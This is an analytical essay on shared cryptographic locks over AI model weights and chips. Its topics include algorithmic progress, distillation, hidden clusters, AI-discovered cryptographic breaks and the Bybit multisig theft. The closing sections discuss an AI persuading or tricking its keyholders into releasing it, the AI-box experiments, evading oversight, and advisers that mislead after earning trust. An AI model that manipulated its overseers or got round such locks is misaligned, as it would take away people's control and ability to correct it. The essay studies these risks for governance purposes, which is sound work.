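Suppose two states lock up a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This is a realistic size: backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier models use no more than that. An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. At the sixfold rate, the cost of matching the locked model would fall as follows:

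| Time since training | Compute needed | H100s needed for 90 days | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ FLOP | 26,000 | $810 million |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,300 | $140 million |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 720 | $23 million |

The true rate could be very different. Across the three Llama generations, Ho and colleagues found yearly gains ranging from none (1-fold) to 50-fold. After two years, a party would need 26,000 chips at the lowest rate and about ten at the highest. Their central estimate rose to ninefold a year when they tracked the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models.

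Other estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found gains of two- to sixfold a year. Tadepalli combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, giving the most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. At that rate, matching the locked model after two years would take about 4,200 chips.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, proposes a much higher figure for the narrower task of matching an ability that someone has already reached. A commenter objected that the result depends largely on a few unusually inefficient training runs, such as those of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. If so, a jointly held model would be especially quick to rebuild if its training had been inefficient.

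These figures also rest largely on data from before 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict unseen text before their final stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so this doesn't show that efficiency is improving seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was applying two years of accumulated research at once after struggling to scale up. If so, the error would not keep falling as fast. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, who considers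 better use of compute a very large part of the recent acceleration.

### What the example leaves out

The 720 chips cover one successful training run, but not failed runs, experiments, data, staff, or the chips needed to use the model widely afterwards. A party working in secret might also fall behind in algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, so a project with few chips could not count on the sixfold rate unless others published their discoveries.

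Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this, finding that a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain for very small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. At the scale of models from 2023, 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to the transformer design that language models now use. Because the average rate of progress depends on such rare breakthroughs, it is a poor predictor of the gain over any particular two years.

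The example also treats the locked model as a fixed target. Without an agreement, the leading developers would keep improving their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have increased the compute in their largest training runs about fivefold a year. At that rate, those runs would be 25 times larger after two years. Better algorithms help them too. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect whoever has the most compute to stay ahead, and think that an agreement only needs to govern the most advanced systems at any given time.

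That argument is weaker if the agreement bars both states from training anything larger than the locked model, because a small project elsewhere can then catch up with them. A lead also helps little against a model that is dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as one that can design a weapon. Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists specialised models of this kind among the limits of controlling chips.

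### Chips without locks

When locked chips first go on sale, almost all existing AI chips will lack locks. Ansari cites an estimate that locks would take about four years to become widespread after engineers developed them. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed to match a given model would fall by a factor of about 1,300 in that time.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records. Most of these chips belong to a few large companies with a limited number of data centres, so the census could find the great majority. Owners could return some chips to have guarantee processors fitted, and inspectors could visit at random to check that nobody was gathering the rest into large clusters. But a government could tell companies to falsify their records, and nobody could prove that it had no secret data centre. US export controls on AI chips have already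 led to widespread smuggling.

Aarne and Petrie think the number of missing chips could become small, perhaps comparable to what someone could assemble from consumer hardware. They would exempt gaming chips, even though these are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips, because a state that bought them in bulk would attract attention. This is much more reassuring for a cluster of 26,000 chips than for one of 720.

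Finding one secret site would also damage trust in everything else declared by the state that hid it. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover if that state accepted more intrusive inspections for a time, provided the violation had not already given it a large lead.

### Training across distant sites

A state could split its hidden chips among several buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Companies prefer a few big data centres while large runs are legal, but a ban would give violators a reason to spread their chips out. In the example above, matching the locked model would take five or six such sites at the start, but only one after a year.

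Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of declared chips, although this would not restrict chips that inspectors have never seen. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it but an outside connection too slow for training, which requires chips to exchange large amounts of data. The outside connection could still carry the text that people send to and receive from a finished model.

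Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model on a very large number of home computers. Even if they are right, a state would find it much easier to train one across a dozen hidden warehouses.

### Copying a model through its answers

A party that is allowed to use the locked model could also rebuild it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The keyholder could send the locked model many thousands of questions, save the answers, and train its own model on them. It would never need to see the weights, and the other keyholders could have approved every question.

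Distillation can make the new model appear to have needed less compute than it did, because part of its ability comes from the large run that produced the locked model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that rules on training compute often fail to count distillation and synthetic training data, though modern developers rely heavily on both. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for a related reason, so a keyholder that was allowed to query the locked model might rebuild it with less compute than the sixfold rate implies.

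Slow methods of joint use limit this kind of copying. At the 5.2 minutes per token that Yu and colleagues reported for homomorphic encryption on one chip, a year of continuous use would yield about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A model running at normal speed inside a trusted execution environment could produce that much text quickly. To limit copying, the keyholders would then have to ration its answers, accept only brief ones, or watch for questions that seemed designed to produce training data, all of which make the model less useful to the parties that share it.

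### An agreement that weakens with age

A state that could rebuild the system on a few hundred hidden chips would be more likely to gain a head start before anyone noticed. This would raise P(W|D) in the model and make cheating more attractive, even if every lock still worked. The other state could do the same, but neither would know how much progress the other had made.

To keep the agreement stable, states would have to tighten the limits on unlocked clusters as algorithms improved. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate these limits continually, since no lock can stop a country with its own chip factories from making unrestricted chips. A state that already had a hidden cluster would have a strong incentive to make those talks fail.

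## Whether the cryptography holds against AI codebreaking

A party that could break the mathematics behind the keys would not need hidden chips or a stolen key share. Secret sharing is equally strong against every attacker, however intelligent, but digital signatures, attestation and most encryption are safe only while nobody knows a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. In 2026, AI systems made progress on several problems of this kind.

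### Secrets that no computation can recover

Shamir's scheme has what cryptographers call unconditional security. Better mathematics does not help an attacker who holds fewer than k shares, because those shares contain no information about the key.

Most proposals encrypt the weights and split only the short key into shares, but the owners could split the weights themselves. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Each weight gets its own random line, and each keyholder stores one point from every line, so each share is also 2 terabytes. Three keyholders would need 6 terabytes in total, which fits on a few ordinary disks.

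No scheme with this guarantee can make the shares smaller than the weights. Suppose A and B split 2 terabytes of weights under a 2-of-2 rule, and B's share is only 1 terabyte. Combined with A's share, each possible value of B's share produces at most one set of weights. There are far fewer 1-terabyte files than 2-terabyte files, so A could rule out almost every possible set of weights without B's help.

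The guarantee depends on how the owners make and deliver the shares. A 2-of-2 rule uses 2 terabytes of random numbers, and a 4-of-5 rule uses 6 terabytes. If a program generates all of these numbers from a 32-byte seed, an attacker only has to find the seed. If the owners send a share over the internet under ordinary encryption, a rival can record the traffic and decrypt it years later, a risk they can avoid by sending the share on a disk by courier.

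Using the weights brings back the weaker kind of security, which depends on some problem being hard to solve. If B releases its share after checking an attestation report, the release is only as safe as the signature on the report. Computing on the shares can avoid this when there are at least three parties. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson proved in 1988 that such a group can compute any function with unconditional security, as long as the parties have private channels and follow the protocol, and fewer than half of them pool what they see. Two rivals cannot do this without a dealer they both trust or a problem they both believe to be hard.

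### Locks that rest on hard problems

No digital signature can be unconditionally secure, because the public key determines the private key. Suppose the public key is the remainder when 8 raised to the power of the private key is divided by 103. The private key 5 from the earlier signing example then gives the public key 14. An attacker who sees the 14 can find the private key by trying 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, which give 8, 64, 100, 79 and 14.

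This toy system has only 17 possible private keys. Most signatures today use elliptic curves, and a typical elliptic-curve system has about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. The best published attack takes about the square root of that number of steps, or 2¹²⁸, so cryptographers say that such a key has 128 bits of security. Losing one bit of security halves the attacker's work. Nobody has proved that a much faster attack is impossible.

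Splitting the private key among several keyholders doesn't protect against an attacker who can calculate it from the public key. The threshold stops a minority of keyholders from signing, but this attacker needs no shares, so a 4-of-5 lock is no harder to break this way than a lock with one owner.

| What the cryptography protects | What an attacker gains by breaking it | Whether a new algorithm helps afterwards |
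|---|---|---|
| Stored, encrypted weights | A readable model, from any copy of the file | Not for copies already taken |
| Key shares sent over a network | The shares, from recorded traffic | Only if the keyholders also replace the shares and the secret |
| Licences and rule changes | The power to sign alone | Yes, for later signatures |
| Attestation reports | Keys sent to a false device | Yes, but not for weights already released |

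### An attack that reviewers had missed

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most older signatures if anyone built a large enough one. NIST had been considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on it that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Earlier work had shown that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, and the model found one. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the work.

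The Hacker News (2026) lists Anthropic's estimates for the three sizes of HAWK:

| Version | Work to break it before | Work to break it after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

The two larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. But according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, restoring the intended security would take keys twice as long, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. The attack affected no deployed threshold scheme, because no product used HAWK and the attack does not carry over to ML-DSA, the standard for which researchers are building threshold versions. However, it weakens the argument that a scheme is safe because experts have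 studied it for a few years.

The same model improved an attack on AES, the cipher that would normally encrypt stored weights. It made the attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack works only against a version with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10, so full AES remains secure against it. The attack also requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, which is impossible to obtain in practice. The model took about a week to find this attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Keyholders who heard that a rival had broken their encryption could face a similar wait before they knew whether to believe it.

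### Shorter RSA keys

The security of RSA, an older signature and encryption system, depends on how hard it is to factor a number in the public key into its two primes. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the factoring record was broken twice within 16 days in September 2026. The second time, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs) and factored an 896-bit number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to some 1,100 chips running at once.

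This achievement came more from engineering than from new mathematics. By the usual formula for the running time of the best published factoring method, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit key, and a 2048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much. At Weis's speed, factoring would take roughly 900 GPU-years for a 1024-bit key and a trillion for a 2048-bit key.

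In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found easier ways to forge signatures and factor keys for 1024-bit RSA. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The attacks would therefore weaken a threshold scheme that still used 1024-bit keys, but not one with keys of the recommended length.

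*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a single forgery takes four billion queries. In a forgery attack, a query normally means getting the real signer to sign a message of the attacker's choice. This matters for the design of licences because human keyholders would notice four billion requests, but an automated licence service might not. By Petrie's estimate of 2 billion licences a day, the service would reach that number in two days, and the chips' owners supply the random numbers that it signs.

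### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a long list of simple conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that its hardest cases take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that an AI system had found. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's version came with a computer-checked proof.

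Anyone can rewrite the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem, but the rewritten problem has many more variables than the key has bits, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm could still be slower than trying every key. Suppose the search for a 128-bit key becomes a problem with n = 10,000 variables. An algorithm with an illustrative running time of 2 to the power of n / log₂ n would need about 2⁷⁵³ steps, while trying every key takes 2¹²⁸.

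An algorithm that is faster than exponential can still be very slow. The best published factoring method has been of this kind for decades, and engineers have responded by making RSA keys longer. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis and lost their support when it was refuted, but no deployed threshold scheme depends on it for security.

### What P versus NP would settle

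P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open at the start of December 2026. A practical method for solving all such problems would break every public-key signature, since anyone can easily check whether a guessed private key matches the public key. It would also break encryption with short keys. Weights split directly into shares by Shamir's method would stay secret, because an attacker with too few shares has no way to check a guess.

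But "easy" here means only that the time needed to solve a problem grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would prove that P equals NP but would be too slow to break any real cryptography.

A proof that P and NP differ would not by itself show that cryptographic keys are secure. It would show that some cases of some problems are hard, but cryptography needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. It would probably not settle whether factoring or the elliptic curve problems used in cryptography are hard either, because none of these is known to be among the hardest problems in NP, and they could have fast solutions even if P and NP differ. Eisele says a research version of Claude found a proof in November that separates VP from VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP. The same limits apply to that proof.

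### Discoveries that nobody has published

None of these published results affected a deployed threshold scheme of normal strength, but an unpublished one may. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the American codemaking and codebreaking agency, and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm.

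In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that the NSA's accompanying advice told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, and for pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses keys of similar length. The advice did not list RSA. From this, Valsorda concludes that someone had probably weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519, with a method that needs no quantum computer.

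A weakness in the P-256 elliptic curve would matter a great deal for shared keys if it extended to the schemes they use. FROST, a well-known protocol for threshold Schnorr signatures, usually runs on curves the same size as P-256. BLS signatures, which are popular because keyholders can easily combine their contributions, use pairings. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) asks whether the weakness extends to both and finds no public answer.

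The evidence is indirect. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, said that nothing shows AI has cracked modern encryption. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its own list ten years earlier, so leaving it out again proves little. But Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was "broken", in the technical sense of being weaker than expected. Google plans that on 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys held by the authorities that certify websites. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a separate claim that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA keys.

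Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, considers a version of the elliptic-curve rumour in which the security of an N-bit key falls from N/2 bits to N/3. A 256-bit key would then have about 85 bits of security instead of 128. Cook estimates that breaking one key might then cost around $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion. Few criminals would pay $100 million, but a state might, since that is about an eighth of the estimated cost of the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

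The price of an attack also depends on how the keyholders sign. If every chip checks one joint public key, breaking that key gives the attacker control of all the chips. If the chips count a separate signature from each keyholder, a state that holds one key under a 4-of-5 rule must forge three more signatures, at a cost of perhaps $300 million. But int08h raises the possibility that the attack relies on a giant table computed once. Each further key on the same curve might then be cheap to break, so separate signatures would add little to the price.

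### Why a party might hide a break

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it in July. A state bound by a shared lock would have a strong reason to keep such an attack secret. If it could forge the other keyholders' approval, it could issue itself licences or change the rules on its own chips, and the signatures would look valid. In Aarne and Petrie's model, such a hidden head start makes cheating more attractive.

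Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the NSA knew of the elliptic-curve weakness when it changed its list of approved algorithms in 2015, and kept it secret so that it could read other people's messages. There is no public proof, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that only people with access to classified information could settle the matter. Soghoian adds that the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself.

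If the United States and China had shared a lock, the December disclosures would have created a similar imbalance between them. American companies informed the US government, but the public statement did not name the affected algorithms, so a Chinese keyholder would have had to guess which locks to replace.

Companies can choose not to use AI to look for attacks on cryptography. int08h quotes a report that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring and 3-SAT. Rival states are unlikely to show the same restraint. The attempt on HAWK cost $100,000, and a state could hide a search of that size in its ordinary use of a capable model, perhaps even the jointly held one.

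Keyholders can detect some forgeries by keeping records. Under a 2-of-2 rule, B takes part in every genuine signature. If B finds a valid signature it did not help make, someone has broken the scheme or stolen a share. This works only if B sees the signature, and a state could prevent that by using forged licences only on chips at a secret site.

### Signature schemes wired into silicon

In Petrie's main design for a chip lock, the manufacturer permanently builds the public key and the circuit that checks signatures into the chip. The signatures use ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve algorithm. Because the key and circuit can't be changed, nobody can substitute their own key, but if ECDSA fails, the only remedy is to replace the chips, which would take years.

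This is one reason Petrie would mix several kinds of security block on each chip. Some would use public-key algorithms that resist quantum computers, and others would use AES with a secret key that the chip shares with whoever issues the licences. An attacker who broke ECDSA would gain little if only a quarter of the blocks relied on it.

One kind of block uses no cryptographic algorithm at all:

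1. The manufacturer stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the keyholders a copy.
2. To request a licence, the block names 50 of the positions at random.
3. The keyholders reply with the bits at those positions, and the block compares them with its own.

An attacker who has seen 100 licences knows at most 5,000 of the bits. On average, they would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request, which leaves 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities. If the block allows one guess a second, trying them all takes about a year. No mathematical discovery can speed this up, but someone who opens the chip and reads the bits defeats that block.

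Two rivals could adapt this design by storing a separate list of bits for each rival and requiring both to answer. For a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each, one rival's list would take 1.25 terabytes. A joint public key is much more convenient, but it gives attackers a single target.

### Two schemes at once

The same principle works in software. A guarantee processor could require two signatures on every rule change, one from an older scheme and one from ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. If each scheme had a 10 per cent chance of failing during the chip's life, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 per cent. The failures may not be independent, because an AI system that can break one scheme might also break the other. If half of each scheme's failures coincided with a failure of the other, the chance of both failing would be 5 per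 cent.

The chip must require both signatures. If it accepts either one, for instance to stay compatible with older equipment, an attacker only has to forge the weaker. Valsorda makes a similar point about websites, which are secure only once browsers no longer trust any vulnerable key. Requiring two schemes also means the keyholders have two private keys to protect, and if they lose either one, they can't unlock the chip.

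To protect a key share in transit, the sender can also split it into two random-looking parts and encrypt each under a different scheme, so that an attacker must break both schemes to recover the share. The NSA had long discouraged such combinations, but in its December advice it accepts a common one that combines elliptic-curve cryptography with ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant standard for exchanging keys.

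### Changing the algorithm later

Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the real measure of readiness is now "agility", the ability to replace an algorithm quickly. Guarantee processors run software, so they could receive new algorithms as updates. But a processor checks that an update is genuine by verifying its signature, so an attacker who has broken that signature scheme can install updates too.

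The update channel therefore needs a separate and more conservative scheme. Hash-based signatures are the obvious candidate, because they rely only on a scrambling function that is hard to reverse. They don't have the algebraic structure that attacks on HAWK and RSA exploit. They are awkward to produce jointly from key shares, but updates are rare, so the chip could require a separate signature from each approver.

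Under shared control, a state that has secretly broken the old algorithm can veto the update that replaces it, much as a state that had freed its own chips could veto a repair. To get around such a veto, approvers could agree in advance that the chips will switch to a reserve algorithm on a fixed date or when fewer approvers than usual sign. This would be safe only if the reserve were at least as strong as the original, because otherwise a minority could force everyone onto a weaker algorithm.

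The quickest repair for elliptic curves is a larger key. Under the attack Cook describes, the larger curve P-384 would have 128 bits of security, the level people had expected from P-256. Threshold protocols for ECDSA can use P-384 with few changes. Valsorda considers P-384 and RSA only stopgaps, because attacks improve and quantum computers may eventually break both.

ML-DSA and ML-KEM are the intended replacements, and both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards after assessing lattice research that Anthropic had published three days earlier. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers also found that this research did not threaten cryptography in use. NIST's statement did not mention the undisclosed discoveries.

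A cryptographic scheme that resists quantum computers may still be vulnerable to new mathematical attacks. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, was meant to resist both. SIKE, an earlier candidate for post-quantum standardization, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. A serious advance against lattice problems could also affect the homomorphic encryption that rivals might use to run a model jointly, since most of those systems rely on such problems.

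### NIST's threshold programme

NIST has studied threshold cryptography since 2018 but has not yet issued a standard for it. Its current call for submissions is meant to collect reference material. The programme covers signatures, encryption, key generation and homomorphic encryption. NIST held its latest workshop in January 2026.

Much of the programme's early work dealt with the older signature types. One NIST report is about threshold versions of Schnorr signatures and EdDSA. NIST now intends to retire these signature types, and in December the NSA advised organisations to look for them in their systems. In October, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) set out the move to quantum-resistant algorithms in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). On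 3 December, NIST promised a faster timetable.

Chips with built-in locks may not be widespread until after NIST retires the older signature types, so their makers cannot count on the threshold signatures that engineers know best. They would have to use threshold ML-DSA, which is still experimental, or have each chip check a separate ML-DSA signature from every keyholder. Separate signatures need only the existing standard, but each takes up a few kilobytes.

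## Whether keyholders can judge what a more capable system asks them to approve

A valid signature proves that a keyholder approved a message but does not show whether they understood it. Requests become harder to understand as AI systems improve, because the system being controlled may know more about a request than the keyholders do, and may have written it. Joint control therefore depends on keyholders refusing requests when they should, even if the cryptography is secure.

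### Two views of human gatekeepers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that people could contain a system far more intelligent than they are. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports his view that such a system might trick its gatekeepers into releasing it, since people are not secure systems. According to a summary by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he thinks developers must set any limits before the system becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards. Researchers have already observed weaker AI systems evading oversight.

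Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt this research. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that developers want a superintelligence to invent things no human could, and that people trying to verify such an invention would be like people studying a machine built by aliens who had a strong reason to trick them. They also say the debate about isolating AI systems is out of date, since AI companies now work hard to connect them to the internet.

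In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether gatekeepers could be persuaded to release an imprisoned AI by playing the AI in an online chat. The Spectator reports that he had two hours and nothing of value to offer, and that at least two gatekeepers released him even though they had been told the "AI" was dangerous. This is weak evidence, because the experiment was tiny and Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations. Each game also had only one gatekeeper, so the experiment did not test a lock that needs two.

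The opposing view is that shared keys can restrain a system even if it is more capable than the keyholders. While a model's weights are encrypted and nobody has assembled the key, no computer can run the model, so it cannot persuade anyone. Once the model is running with limited permissions, it still needs signatures to get more chips or wider access, and it cannot produce them through intelligence alone. If the rule requires three signatures, it has to persuade three keyholders.

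A RAND report suggests that many existing barriers to information "might be sufficient to also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent". *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this claim and argues that humans have already defeated several of these barriers. The Stuxnet computer worm reached machines that had no internet connection, and an attacker can get around cryptography by manipulating someone who holds a key.

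These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different moments. Bostrom's worry applies once the system, or another AI system with similar aims, can communicate with the keyholders. A lock on starting a training run applies before that point. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says that methods such as isolation seem only to stall a superintelligence. But a delay may be valuable to rivals if they use it to study the system or negotiate. A review in Lawfare says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave some questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI system (one whose aims conflict with those of its developers) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

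### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing a key. It was the largest recorded theft of its kind. Bybit kept the money in a "cold wallet", which is meant to be hard to reach from the internet. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), at least three people had to approve any transfer through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used service for wallets with several keyholders.

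The theft went as follows:

1. Hackers from North Korea's Lazarus Group tricked their way into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid attention.
2. They changed the code of the web page on which customers review and sign transactions. The change affected only Bybit's wallets, so other customers had no reason to complain.
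3. On 21 February, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer to a "warm wallet" used for daily business. Their screens showed the expected destination.
4. The signers approved it. Their keys signed a different transaction, which gave the hackers control of the cold wallet.
5. The hackers emptied the wallet, taking 401,347 units of the currency ether along with other assets.

According to Calcalist, the security firm Sygnia found that the attack did not begin with a breach of Bybit's own systems. The Block reports that the hackers aimed their code specifically at Bybit's signers. The signature scheme worked correctly, and requiring ten signers instead of three would not have helped if all ten had relied on the same false screen.

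A checking program might have missed the fraud too. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the security researcher Oded Vanunu explains that such programs usually look for unusual transaction patterns. A thief who gets access by deception can make a transaction look normal.

Rival states could guard against this trick better than colleagues can. Each could write its own software for reading a proposed rule change and run it on its own machines. If a change required every state's signature, a single state with an accurate display could stop the fraud by refusing to sign. Rivals would also have more reason to take this precaution, because neither would trust a display the other had supplied.

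### Requests that are honest but hard to understand

A screen that displays a request accurately does not help a keyholder who cannot tell whether the request is safe. Suppose states A and B jointly hold a model that designs a new drug, and each must sign before a laboratory makes the drug. Their experts can test it for known kinds of harm but may miss a kind that nobody has thought of, especially if the model has information about which tests they will run.

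Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A small program can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever its author. Keyholders could therefore restrict a model to questions whose answers they can verify mechanically. This would be safer but would exclude much of what states want from a powerful model, such as military advice or a plan for the economy.

Keyholders also need time to check what they approve. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes an AI system whose work in one day takes people several days to verify. If each day's work took three days to check, reviewers who started immediately would end the first year with two years of checking left. They could slow the system to a third of its speed or approve work they had not read.

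The effect of a backlog depends on whether silence counts as approval or refusal. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, developers may begin a reported training run of moderate size if the treaty's agency has not replied within 30 days, unless the agency extends the deadline. Many proposals at once would put pressure on such an agency, and some runs could begin without review. A lock that treats silence as refusal avoids this danger, but it also stops harmless work.

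### A good record as a reason for trust

Keyholders may come to rely on a system because its past advice was good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 hard questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the condition.

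When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed helpful advisers 67 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without this feedback, they could not reliably distinguish the advisers by conversation alone, and followed the consistently wrong one 48 per cent of the time and the consistently right one 38 per cent.

The first experiment also tested an adviser that argued for a wrong answer after being right in four discussions. In 24 such cases, the adviser moved participants' confidence towards the wrong answer by about 46 points on a 100-point scale. Participants had already been unsure of these answers, which made them easier to sway. In a later experiment, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent of the time.

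A keyholder's position resembles the version without feedback. Keyholders may never learn whether a request they refused was dangerous, and they may learn too late that one they approved was. They could create feedback by mixing in test requests with known flaws, but a capable system might recognise the tests and give good advice only on those.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the largest recent comparison of AI and human persuaders. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI system, a human persuader, or a control group that chatted about something else.

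The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

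AI systems also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

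Keyholders could apply this result through the lock's rules, which could limit a system to a few short messages a day or let it communicate with them only through a fixed form. The limit has been tested only on models from 2025 and early 2026, though, and a more capable system might need fewer words.

<br>

The AI systems' influence on opinions also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The decline would not help keyholders who had unlocked a model's weights, because one approval is enough for someone to copy them. It would help more with an operating licence, because the system would have to persuade keyholders at each renewal. Keyholders could also require a second vote after a delay, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how much influence remains after a few days or weeks.

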